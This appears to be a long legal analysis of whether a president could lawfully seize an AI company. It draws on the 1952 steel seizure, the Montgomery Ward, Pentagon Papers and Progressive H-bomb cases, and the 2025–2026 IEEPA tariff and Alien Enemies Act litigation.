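Jackson's vote was surprising because, as attorney general in 1941, he had publicly defended Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in California. In the steel case he wrote that the two seizures were very different, and that a judge should not treat an advocate's press statements as legal authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

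Two less famous opinions may matter more for AI. Justice Harold Burton relied on the 1947 vote, but noted that the steel strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and did not say what a president could do in those situations. Justice Tom Clark agreed only with the result. He thought presidents have extensive authority in grave emergencies, but must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for that type of crisis. If Congress has not laid one down, he thought their power depends on how serious the crisis is.

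Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began with the war, which had lasted almost two years and caused more than 108,000 casualties. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the fighting started. The army, weapons and help for allies that Congress had ordered all required steel, so Vinson saw Truman as carrying out Congress's own programs. Truman had also reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said that it could overrule him, but Congress had done nothing. Vinson pointed out that Taft-Hartley's procedures were optional, because the act provided that a president "may" use them, and that no statute prohibited the seizure.

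Four justices, Clark and the three dissenters, believed that a president could act alone in a serious enough emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for it. Black, Douglas and Jackson disagreed, and Burton and Frankfurter avoided deciding. So Truman might well have won if Congress had never voted on seizure in 1947. An AI developer challenging a seizure would need to find a similar vote, and Congress has not held one on taking over AI companies.

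### The strike that followed

The government returned the mills on June 2, and the steelworkers walked out immediately. Their strike lasted about seven weeks and was, at the time, the longest and most expensive in the history of the American steel industry. Courts that reject an emergency claim rarely learn whether the emergency was real, but in this case the strike the president had warned about happened.

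Korman reports, citing David McCullough's biography of Truman, that the strike put 600,000 steelworkers and more than 1.4 million workers in other industries out of work, that the country lost 21 million tons of steel, and that arms production fell by a third. General James Van Fleet, who had commanded American troops in Korea, said in 1953 that they had been short of ammunition in the summer and early fall of 1952.

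Truman's officials were therefore right that a strike would hurt the war effort, but it is harder to say how badly it did. The source for Van Fleet's report is Truman's memoirs, and Truman never forgave the Court. His advisers had also warned in late 1951, before any strike, that some kinds of ammunition were low, so the strike cannot explain the whole shortage. Neither the figure for arms production nor Van Fleet's account shows that soldiers died or lost ground because of the strike.

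Truman's conduct makes it hard to believe that he accepted the stronger version of his own claim, that a stoppage of even a few days would be a catastrophe. Under Taft-Hartley he could have asked a court to stop the strike for up to 80 days. He had vetoed that law in 1947 and did not seriously consider using it in April. In June he asked Congress for a seizure law instead. According to EBSCO's *Steel mill closure*, the Senate rejected the request and advised him to use Taft-Hartley, but he ignored the advice. He refused to use it even while the mills stood idle, because he thought the union would resent it. A judge in an AI case could likewise ask why the president had not used measures that were already available, without needing to know anything about AI.

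The two sides settled on July 24 for 21 cents an hour and $5.20 more per ton of steel, close to the terms they had nearly agreed on May 3. So the Supreme Court's temporary condition on wages may have done more to cause the strike than its final ruling did.

### Montgomery Ward and the size of the war

Truman may have lost because Korea was too small a war. Congress never declared it, many Americans had turned against it, and nearly every major newspaper attacked the seizure. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's former attorney general, later took roughly this view. He described the steel emergency as a product of "the cooler issues of peace", unlike the seizure he had defended in 1944.

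That was the seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with about 30 million customers. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, note that the government took over companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, and that this seizure was the most controversial. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes. In April 1944 Roosevelt ordered officials to seize the Chicago headquarters, and soldiers carried Avery out of the building in front of a press photographer. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the property in less than two weeks, before a judge could rule on the seizure. The company had also sued the board, but in *Montgomery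 Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board* (1944), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said he had not needed to consider the president's right to seize.

Avery still refused to comply, so in December 1944 Roosevelt took over company facilities in nine cities, and this time the government itself went to court to have the seizure declared lawful. Unlike Truman in 1952, it could rely on a statute, passed in 1943, that let a president seize any plant equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of materials useful in the war. The court had to decide whether retailing counted as production under that statute.

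In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on January 27 that the president had no authority to seize the company. He consulted several dictionaries and found none in which "production" included distribution. He also quoted *Endo*, which the Supreme Court had decided the month before, for the rule that wartime laws restrain citizens no more than their words clearly require. He rejected the argument that the president could seize the company without a statute. But he suspended his ruling during the appeal, so the Army kept the stores.

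The Seventh Circuit reversed him, two to one, in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The majority said that judges should read war statutes liberally, and it borrowed a peacetime labor law's broad definition of "production", which included handling and transporting goods. On its reading, even children who collected waste paper were engaged in production. The majority accepted officials' sworn opinions about the harm that Avery's defiance could do, and it declined to decide whether the president could have acted without the statute.

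The majority also cited Montgomery Ward's own statements against it. The company had filed 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods, telling the government that the war effort needed its merchandise, so it could hardly deny its connection to the war afterwards. An AI developer that asks Washington for chips or electricity on the grounds that its models are vital to national security should expect the same argument.

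Officials returned the property on October 18, 1945, after the war had ended. The Supreme Court then set aside the appeals ruling and ordered the case dismissed in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S.* (1945). The government had held the stores for almost ten months without a final ruling that it was allowed to.

This comparison can't show whether the size of the war made the difference, because Roosevelt had both a bigger war and a better statute. But size clearly didn't decide everything, since Sullivan ruled against the president while American forces were still fighting Germany and Japan, and the four judges who reached the merits split evenly. The war seems to have mattered mostly by making judges more willing to stretch the wording of a statute. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute in the Supreme Court too. A president who claims that model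 weights are "materials" would be asking judges for a similar stretch, with a weaker case for it if there were no war.

### Steel and model weights

Steel was easier for a court to deal with than an AI model would be. Everyone knew the military needed steel for shells, officials could count it in tons, and the government could give the mills back. Truman's order provided for their return once national defense no longer required the seizure. A judge can't see or measure what a model contributes to national defense, and if the government loses, it can return the data centers and keep a copy of the model's weights.

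The first day of the lawsuit would matter much more in an AI case than it did in 1952. Judge Holtzoff could refuse a restraining order without deciding the case, because the mills would still be there in June. If a judge followed him in an AI case, officials could copy the weights that night. The Supreme Court's order of May 3, which barred wage increases until it ruled, is a better example to follow. A judge could let officials into the building but forbid them to copy anything until she had ruled. That would be harder to enforce than the ban on wage increases, because a secret copy might never be discovered, while millions of people would hear about a raise in the steel industry. Justice Black's reasoning on harm would also help the company. He thought that running someone else's business would cause damage too difficult to measure, and the damage from giving away a company's most valuable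 secret would be even harder to measure.

The forecast in an AI case would also be harder to check. After seven weeks without steel, people had figures to compare with Lovett's warning. If the government took over an AI company and China never gained a decisive lead, the president could say the takeover worked, and nobody could prove otherwise.

The company would reply that none of this affects the main holding. Black asked who may order the seizure of private property, and his answer would be the same if the property were a data center. A judge can decide whether Congress has authorized a takeover without understanding how a model works or seeing any secret evidence. Frankfurter added that Congress had expected industrial crises to give enough warning for it to pass a law. The AI race has given plenty of warning, since Biden's emergency declaration is three years old.

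I think this reply is right about the product but too confident about the authority. Truman lost because Congress had refused to authorize seizures to settle strikes, and the government would argue that Congress has never made a choice about AI. It would then cite Justice Clark, who wrote that when Congress has not made a choice, the president's power depends on the gravity of the crisis. It would also describe a decisive Chinese lead as the kind of threatened attack on which Justice Burton reserved judgment. The judge would then have to look at the intelligence after all.

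## The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

In the steel case, the justices could believe everything Truman's officials swore about ammunition and still rule that he had no authority to take the mills. In two later cases, judges found it harder to avoid assessing the government's evidence, because the government asked them to stop a publication on the grounds that it would endanger the country. In 1971, while American troops were fighting in Vietnam, the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the war, and lost about two weeks after it first sued. In 1979, with no fighting under way, it tried to stop a small magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and kept the article out of print for more than six months. If judges deferred because of fighting, the government should have had more success in 1971 than in 1979.

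### The Pentagon Papers

On June 13, 1971, the New York Times began printing extracts from a classified 47-volume Defense Department study of American decisions on Vietnam. The newspaper had spent about three months examining a leaked copy. The government sued the Times on June 15 and the Washington Post three days later, seeking a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, so the government needs a very strong justification to get one.

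The trial judges in New York and Washington each ruled against the government within about a day of hearing the evidence. The appeals courts disagreed with each other, and the Supreme Court heard the case on June 26, less than two hours after it received the briefs. On June 30, six justices ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a three-paragraph joint opinion, they said only that the government had not met its burden. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the six in the majority gave quite different reasons.

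Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for such orders. Justice William Brennan would allow one only if the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the endangering of a troopship at sea. He complained that the government had argued only that harm "could" or "might" happen. Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White agreed with the government that publishing some of the documents would do harm. But Stewart could not say that it would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and White stressed that Congress had never authorized such injunctions. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied entirely on Congress, which had refused in 1917 and again in 1957 to ban the publication of such material.

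The war did little to help the government's case. The government's lawyers cited the president's power as commander in chief, but Douglas replied that war powers come from a declaration of war, which Congress had not made. He had also read the government's secret list of the most sensitive passages and found that it was "all history, not future events", with nothing more recent than 1968. Only Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, gave much weight to the fighting. He feared that publication could get soldiers killed and prolong the war.

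Justice John Harlan, dissenting with Blackmun and Chief Justice Warren Burger, thought judges should hardly have looked at the documents. He would have let them check only that the dispute really concerned foreign relations and that the secretary of state or defense had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm. He quoted a 1948 opinion in which Justice Jackson wrote that judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for foreign policy decisions. Harlan was writing about diplomatic history, which any judge can read, so his reasoning would give judges even more reason to defer about physics.

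Burger objected mainly to how quickly the courts handled the case. He wrote that no judge at any level knew all the facts, and that the lawyers on both sides often couldn't answer factual questions. Although the case moved quickly, temporary orders kept the Times from continuing its series for about two weeks, and Brennan thought every one of those orders was unconstitutional.

### Morland's article

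Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken five college science courses and had no security clearance. He spent six months reading public documents, visiting weapons factories and interviewing scientists to work out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. His article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, argued that nuclear secrecy mainly protected the people who made weapons policy from public debate. Knoll, Morland and colleagues (1979) tell the magazine's side of the case in the issue that finally printed the article.

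On February 27, 1979, the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. Officials said much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts so the rest could appear. The editors declined. On March 7 their lawyer said the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued the next day.

The first judge withdrew, and the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. He issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and planned a fuller hearing for a week later, but both sides asked for more time, so he held it on March 26 (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

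Unlike in 1971, the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act treats all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "restricted data" unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction. On the government's reading, Morland could break the law by publishing something he had worked out for himself.

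### Physics by affidavit

Warren decided the technical dispute from sworn written statements and the lawyers' arguments. This is normal for a preliminary injunction, but it meant he didn't see the scientists cross-examined.

The secretaries of state, defense and energy swore that publication would harm national security. Only Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, claimed expertise in weapons design. One of the others, apparently Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, admitted that he had no scientific training and was relying on other officials' affidavits, according to the excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The government's best evidence came from the heads of the two weapons laboratories and from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics. Bethe wrote that the article correctly described the essential design, despite some technical errors, and that he didn't believe scientists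 outside the government's weapons programs knew that design. According to another affidavit, the countries with hydrogen bombs had each taken two to nine years to develop them after their first atomic bombs. The government argued that Morland's article could shorten that time for other countries.

Some weapons physicists sided with the magazine too. In *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, Morland describes Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, as the star witness for the defense. Theodore Postol and several colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory also supported the magazine. The defense scientists argued that a competent physicist could reach the same ideas from public sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, and one of them wrote that this would take hours rather than years.

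The two sides disagreed more about how easily an outsider could piece together the public hints than about how the bomb worked. A defense witness pointed out that people who work with classified information may struggle to judge what others can deduce without it. That was a good criticism of the government's experts, but it also applied to Kidder, who had known for years how the bomb worked. That knowledge could have made the hints look more obvious to him than they were.

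Physicists outside the weapons programs would have been better placed to say what an outsider could deduce, but the secrecy rules kept them from giving useful evidence. Five academic physicists signed affidavits saying that the basic concepts were already widely known, but they could not compare those concepts with what Morland had written. None of them could legally read his article, because the Justice Department had refused security clearances to three of them before the hearing and the other two refused on principle to be cleared. The government also had much of Kidder's affidavit and one of Postol's put in the court's secret file, where scientists without clearances could not check them.

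Warren considered appointing a panel of experts as the court's own witnesses but decided they would only add more opinions to a dispute in which "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" already disagreed completely. Rejecting the panel was probably a mistake, because a neutral expert with a clearance could have questioned both sides and answered the narrow question of how much work it would take to get from the published hints to the design.

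Judge Warren read the material himself and found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He called Bethe's affidavit impressive and supported his own finding with two arguments that require no knowledge of physics. First, French physicists in the late 1930s missed an elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year, so a simple idea can be hard to see. Second, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, which suggested that the secret was hard to find. The second argument is weak, because Warren also wrote that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, advanced industry and a group of talented scientists. That could explain the small number of countries even if everyone knew the secret.

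The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, had urged Warren to let the two sides settle. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. So on March 26 Warren proposed a different kind of panel, made up of five mediators: two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearances, and they would have ten days to discuss which passages to cut. Warren gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept, and said he would issue the injunction if either refused.

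The panel could have shortened the article, but it would not have told Warren which scientists were right. The editors turned the panel down, and Knoll and colleagues wrote that the Founders had not put mediation in the Bill of Rights. Warren issued the injunction. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), he said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid setting a dangerous precedent.

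### An error that nobody could correct

Warren based his decision largely on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war that killed everyone.

This argument has considerable merit. Even a judge who thinks the government is probably wrong can reasonably prefer to wait if a delay would do limited harm and publication can't be undone. A small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh the near certainty of a moderate one. Warren also thought readers could debate nuclear policy without the technical details, but Morland thought ordinary citizens needed them to form opinions about nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was telling the secret to make his point against secrecy as forcefully as he could.

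But the argument depends on how small the chance is, and Warren never estimated it. He had already found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that at most it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. For that to lead to annihilation, a country would have to be close enough to a bomb for the article to help, build one sooner as a result, and then use it in a war that spread. Each of these could happen, but the chance of all three might be tiny. A judge who doesn't estimate that chance will side with whichever party describes the larger disaster.

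Brennan had rejected this way of reasoning in 1971, when he refused to accept claims that harm merely "could" follow. Warren said that the government had also met Stewart's stricter test from that case, and in one formal finding he wrote that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. But in another he wrote only that the article "could" help a medium-sized country to move faster, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

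The editors also argued that a prior restraint was especially hard to justify when the country was not at war. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had suggested that in wartime the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the location of troops. Warren replied that a nuclear war could now start without warning, so publishing a bomb design in peacetime was like publishing troop movements in a war.

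A government lawyer defending a takeover order would quote this, since it comes close to saying that an arms race can justify what normally requires a war. The company could answer that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb would do, whereas the effects of a decisive Chinese lead in AI can still only be forecast. It could add that Warren chose the option he could reverse if he turned out to be wrong. A judge who lets officials copy model weights can't undo that, so she would have to compare two permanent harms, and the disparity of risk would no longer give her an easy answer.

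### How the case collapsed

In June the editors asked Warren to lift the injunction. They had learned that two secret reports on weapons had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. The government agreed that one report contained all three ideas it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

Warren heard the argument in closed court and rejected it. He held that a mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the "public domain", and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen them. He also compared Morland's article with recent ones in the Milwaukee Sentinel and Fusion magazine, which he found too vague and speculative to reveal the secret.

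Whether the reports were legally in the public domain did not matter if the aim was to keep the design from other countries. A foreign agent could have read a report in the library even if officials had put it there by mistake. The government had the burden of proof, so Warren's uncertainty about who had read the reports should have helped the magazine. In 1971, the justices also had to rule without knowing all the facts, but most of them held that against the government, while Warren held it against the publisher.

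The magazine had also been slow. It asked the Supreme Court to order a faster appeal, but the Court refused in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979) because the editors had taken almost three months to prepare their brief before complaining about the delay. The Times, by contrast, had gone to the Supreme Court the day after its appeals court ruled.

Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who had followed the case, described much the same design in a letter to a senator. The Madison Press Connection, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on September 16, and the government announced the next day that it would drop the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit lifted the injunction on September 28, and its *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) records the dismissal on October 1. The Progressive printed the article unchanged in November.

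In the spring, a defense scientist had predicted that another writer would soon produce a very similar article. Hansen's letter seemed to prove him right, but the lawsuit had drawn attention to the secret and given people clues, so the letter didn't show that someone would have written such an article without it. According to a press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, the government also suspected that weapons scientists had leaked information. The same report says that government lawyers asked the court to protect their secret filings, some of which they considered more sensitive than the article.

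Knoll and colleagues believe that the government gave up because it expected to lose the appeal. That is plausible, since an appeals court might have struck down part of the Atomic Energy Act. But the government would also have had little reason to continue once a newspaper had printed the information. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right. Parker (2009) says in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent in disputes over classified information. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

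### Physics, catastrophe or statute?

The Supreme Court's final ruling in 1971 is not quite comparable with Judge Warren's preliminary ruling in 1979. But the two trial judges in 1971 also ruled quickly on preliminary injunctions, and both refused to grant them. The level of Warren's court alone therefore doesn't explain the different result, and neither does time pressure, since he had more time than they did.

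The technical content probably made Warren depend more on the government. Douglas could read the passages about Vietnam and decide for himself that they were history, but Warren could not check the physics behind Bethe's opinion. Yet Harlan was ready to defer about documents that contained no physics, and Warren tried to compare the texts himself rather than simply accept the government's word. His ignorance of physics may have made his judgment less reliable without being the reason he sided with the government.

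The scale of the harm explains more of what Warren wrote. Brennan had left open whether a court could stop a publication in peacetime if it would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". The government claimed nothing like that about the Pentagon Papers, but in 1979 it did claim something like that about the hydrogen bomb article. Warren also ruled in March that the danger would have justified the injunction even without a statute. If he meant it, the feared catastrophe was enough. But it was easy for him to say, because he did have a statute and his decision didn't depend on the claim.

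He also called the statute the "most vital difference" between the two cases, and the votes of 1971 support him. White and Stewart had both stressed that no law authorized the injunction, and if they had joined the three dissenters, the newspapers would have lost five to four. Marshall had listed the relevant section of the Atomic Energy Act among the secrecy laws Congress had passed. A similar law covering the Pentagon Papers might therefore have changed the result, though Stewart said the courts would still have to decide whether such a law was constitutional. In Jackson's terms, the government moved from one of the two weaker categories in 1971 to the strongest in 1979.

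The two cases can't show which of these explanations is correct. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act because atomic weapons were so destructive and because technical knowledge could help other countries build them, so the Morland case involved technical information, danger and a statute all at once. To separate them, one would need a case about a dangerous technology that no such statute covered, or about a harmless secret that one did cover. The cases also differed because the Times had already published part of its material when the government sued, and White doubted that an injunction would do much good by then, while Morland's article was still unpublished.

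The two cases count against the idea that judges defer to the president whenever the country is at war, and only then. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case during the Vietnam War, but won a preliminary injunction against the hydrogen bomb article when the country was not at war.

A takeover order in an AI race would be close to the hydrogen bomb case without the statute. The evidence would be technical and the claimed danger enormous, but Congress has passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for AI models. The company should win if the statute decided the hydrogen bomb case, but the president has a real chance if the fear of catastrophe decided it. The company would also start from a weaker position than The Progressive, which had the benefit of the presumption against prior restraints. The government had to ask a judge to stop the magazine's article, whereas a president who seizes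 a company acts first and the company has to ask a judge to stop him.

That would leave the judge with Warren's problem of choosing between experts whose claims she can't check. Courts have since faced similar problems with classified evidence about Chinese companies and, in Anthropic's 2026 suit against the Department of War, with technical evidence about AI models.

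## Emergency and war powers claimed without a war, 2025–2026

Judge Warren could rely on a law that Congress had written for the danger he feared. In 2025 President Trump relied on two laws that fitted his purposes less well. He used IEEPA, a 1977 emergency statute, to tax imports from almost every country, and the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom officials accused of belonging to a gang. The United States was not at war with Venezuela or any country whose goods he taxed.

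IEEPA requires a declared emergency, but the Alien Enemies Act requires a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". An AI race emergency would easily meet the first requirement and would probably fail the second, so the lawsuits over these two laws are a good test of how much the absence of fighting matters. Trump lost the case over his IEEPA tariffs, although the Supreme Court did not question the emergencies he had declared. The Alien Enemies Act deportation case that went furthest ended without a binding ruling on whether judges may contradict a president who says the country is being invaded.

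### The tariff emergencies

On February 1, 2025, Trump invoked IEEPA over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China. He put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. On April 2 he declared another emergency, over the country's "large and persistent" trade deficits, and imposed at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent that month.

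An emergency under IEEPA must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Trump's lawyers argued that a tariff is a way of regulating imports.

Two small businesses challenged the tariffs in the federal trial court in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes. Both courts ruled against the president, and so did a divided appeals court in the second case. Importers had to keep paying the tariffs during the lawsuits.

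On February 20, 2026, more than a year after the first tariff orders, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The six justices ruled for the importers without deciding whether the emergencies were valid. Chief Justice Roberts reported what the president had found about drugs and deficits, then asked what the statute allowed the president to do about them. The justices could have rejected the emergencies instead. A trade deficit that has persisted for decades is hardly "unusual", and the plaintiffs were not asking the Court to assess secret intelligence. The government had argued that no court could review the declaration of an emergency, but the Court did not decide that question.

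### What six justices agreed on

Roberts wrote some parts of his opinion for a majority of six and others for only three justices. The six were Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson.

They started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime. So Trump needed a statute, and IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties. The government relied on the word "regulate", one of nine verbs in the law's list of powers. The other eight have nothing to do with raising money, and the government could not name any law in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. It admitted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax,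 so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

The government did not defend the tariffs as an exercise of war powers, and Roberts remarked that the United States "is not at war with every nation in the world". But the government's lawyers still tried to rely on wartime cases. They argued that the Supreme Court had once recognized a president's power to impose tariffs during armed conflict, that Congress had written this power into the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and that Congress had later carried it over into IEEPA, which replaced that act for peacetime emergencies.

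The majority rejected both steps. It reasoned that the old cases on a president's war powers do not help him in peacetime, and that the supposed link between the 1917 and 1977 laws depended on thin evidence of what Congress had intended. In a footnote, it quoted a House committee's 1977 complaint that earlier presidents had turned the 1917 law into "something quite different" from what Congress had envisioned.

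A company fighting a takeover order would certainly quote this passage, in which six justices refused to let a president use wartime precedents to expand a peacetime emergency law. But the passage does not settle the AI case. The government conceded that the president had no peacetime tariff power because the Constitution explicitly gives that power to Congress. It would not make a similar concession about national defense, where the president has powers of his own.

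The majority also declined to say what else "regulate" might cover, and it did not interpret "direct and compel", another phrase in the same list. A president who wanted to control an AI company would probably rely on that phrase.

### The split over major questions

Three of the six justices who ruled against the president, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Judges use it when the words of a law could be stretched to cover what the executive wants, but Congress seems unlikely to have handed over so much power in such vague terms.

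The Court had already used this reasoning several times against the Biden administration. It held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let officials cancel $430 billion of debt, and that a power to protect workers' safety did not let them require vaccination for 84 million people. Roberts thought the tariffs were an even clearer case. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the almost 50 years since it became law. The government said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion. When Congress let presidents set tariffs under other laws, it used words such as "duty" and usually limited the rate, duration or procedure.

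The government asked for two exceptions to the doctrine, and a president in an AI race would want both. One was for emergency laws, which its lawyers said Congress writes broadly to deal with dangers it cannot foresee. Roberts answered that the Court had rejected almost the same argument in the student loan case. He also quoted Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect.

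They also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually wants the president to have room to act. Roberts replied that this made little sense for tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress alone in peacetime. But he limited this answer to tariffs, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of IEEPA led to the same result. Gorsuch accused them of inconsistency. He listed earlier cases in which at least some of them had read broad laws generously, including laws officials had used during the pandemic to require vaccinations, stop evictions and cancel student loans. In the vaccine case, the dissenters had stressed the scope of the crisis.

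Gorsuch wanted to show that the three justices were using his doctrine without admitting it, but his list should also worry an AI developer's lawyers. Kagan and her colleagues voted against the tariffs because of this particular statute's wording. If a president found a more broadly worded law and had a more convincing emergency, some of them might rule for him.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. He argued that "regulate" naturally includes tariffs, because the statute lets a president forbid imports altogether and a tariff is a milder measure. He also relied on a 1975 ruling that upheld Richard Nixon's temporary import surcharge under the 1917 law. In his view, the major questions doctrine should not stop a president from using a broad foreign affairs statute. In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may hand over most of its powers, including the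 tariff power, without limit.

The Court split three ways on whether the doctrine applies to an emergency in foreign affairs. Three justices applied it to the tariffs, three favored an exception for foreign affairs, and three did not need to decide. A company that relies on the doctrine in an AI case therefore starts with three votes, and even those three justices might hesitate to apply it to a power that Congress and the president share.

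### The Alien Enemies Act in court

On March 14, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act against Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. He declared that the gang was carrying out "an invasion or predatory incursion" against the United States, partly at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The proclamation made every Venezuelan member aged 14 or older subject to immediate removal, except for American citizens and permanent residents. Presidents had used the act only three times before, in the War of 1812 and the two world wars.

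The government published the proclamation the next day, when it was already moving prisoners. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington ordered it to stop, but planes already in the air did not turn back. According to CBS News, the administration used the act to deport hundreds of people. Some went to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, and many of them later went to Venezuela in an exchange.

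On April 7, the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift Boasberg's orders, ruling that the prisoners had to seek habeas corpus in the districts where the government was holding them. This ended the nationwide case in Washington and sent many of the disputes to Texas. But the Court required the government to give prisoners enough notice to go to court before removing them.

Less than two weeks later, the government seemed about to remove a group of men from Texas without that notice. Their lawyers filed an emergency motion in the trial court at 12:34 a.m. on April 18. They still had no answer by early afternoon, so they appealed. Just before midnight in Texas, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group. In May it extended that protection and asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to decide whether the act allowed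 the removals and how much notice the men should get. The government could still deport them under other laws.

A Fifth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 against the president on September 2, finding no invasion or predatory incursion. A different pair of the panel's judges accepted the government's new practice of giving seven days' notice, at least on the evidence so far. Four weeks later the full court agreed to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's ruling. Judge Leslie Southwick, who had written for the panel, objected in the Fifth Circuit's *W.M.M. v. Trump* order that rehearing would take "many months" when only the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

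The full court took almost a year, and on August 13, 2026, it dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the proclamation was lawful. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) explained that the government had removed all three named prisoners under ordinary immigration law, so the court could no longer do anything for them. The prisoners' lawyers asked to substitute five other men, and the government did not object. The court refused in a separate order but left the trial judge free to add new plaintiffs.

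Steve Vladeck, a law professor who writes a newsletter about the Supreme Court, thinks the government ended the case because it expected to lose. He argues that, since removals under the act had stopped, a confident government would have gone straight to the Supreme Court after the panel's ruling. This is plausible, but the government may also have preferred to try a conservative appeals court first. Vladeck says there is no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the act since March 15, 2025. He adds that, without a binding ruling, this president or a later one could use the same theory again.

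### May a judge decide that there is an invasion?

The panel's ruling in *W.M.M. v. Trump* no longer has legal force, but it contains the fullest answer to this question. Southwick (2025) separated the facts in the proclamation from the president's description of them.

Southwick deferred completely to the president on the facts, although the prisoners disputed that Maduro's government controlled the gang and, according to Vladeck, American intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the proclamation. He relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to say that the war with Germany had ended for the purposes of the act, although Germany had surrendered three years earlier. The majority thought judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for that question. But *Ludecke* also allowed judges to interpret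 the act, and Southwick reasoned that this would be pointless if they could not then check whether the president's facts fit their interpretation.

Southwick worked out what Congress meant by "invasion" and "predatory incursion" in 1798. He used dictionaries, the Constitution and letters of the period, including one in which the secretary of state distinguished "small, predatory incursions" by the French from an invasion by a large army. He concluded that an invasion is an act of war in which a military force under a foreign nation's control enters the country, and that a predatory incursion is a smaller attack by organized armed forces under a foreign government's direction.

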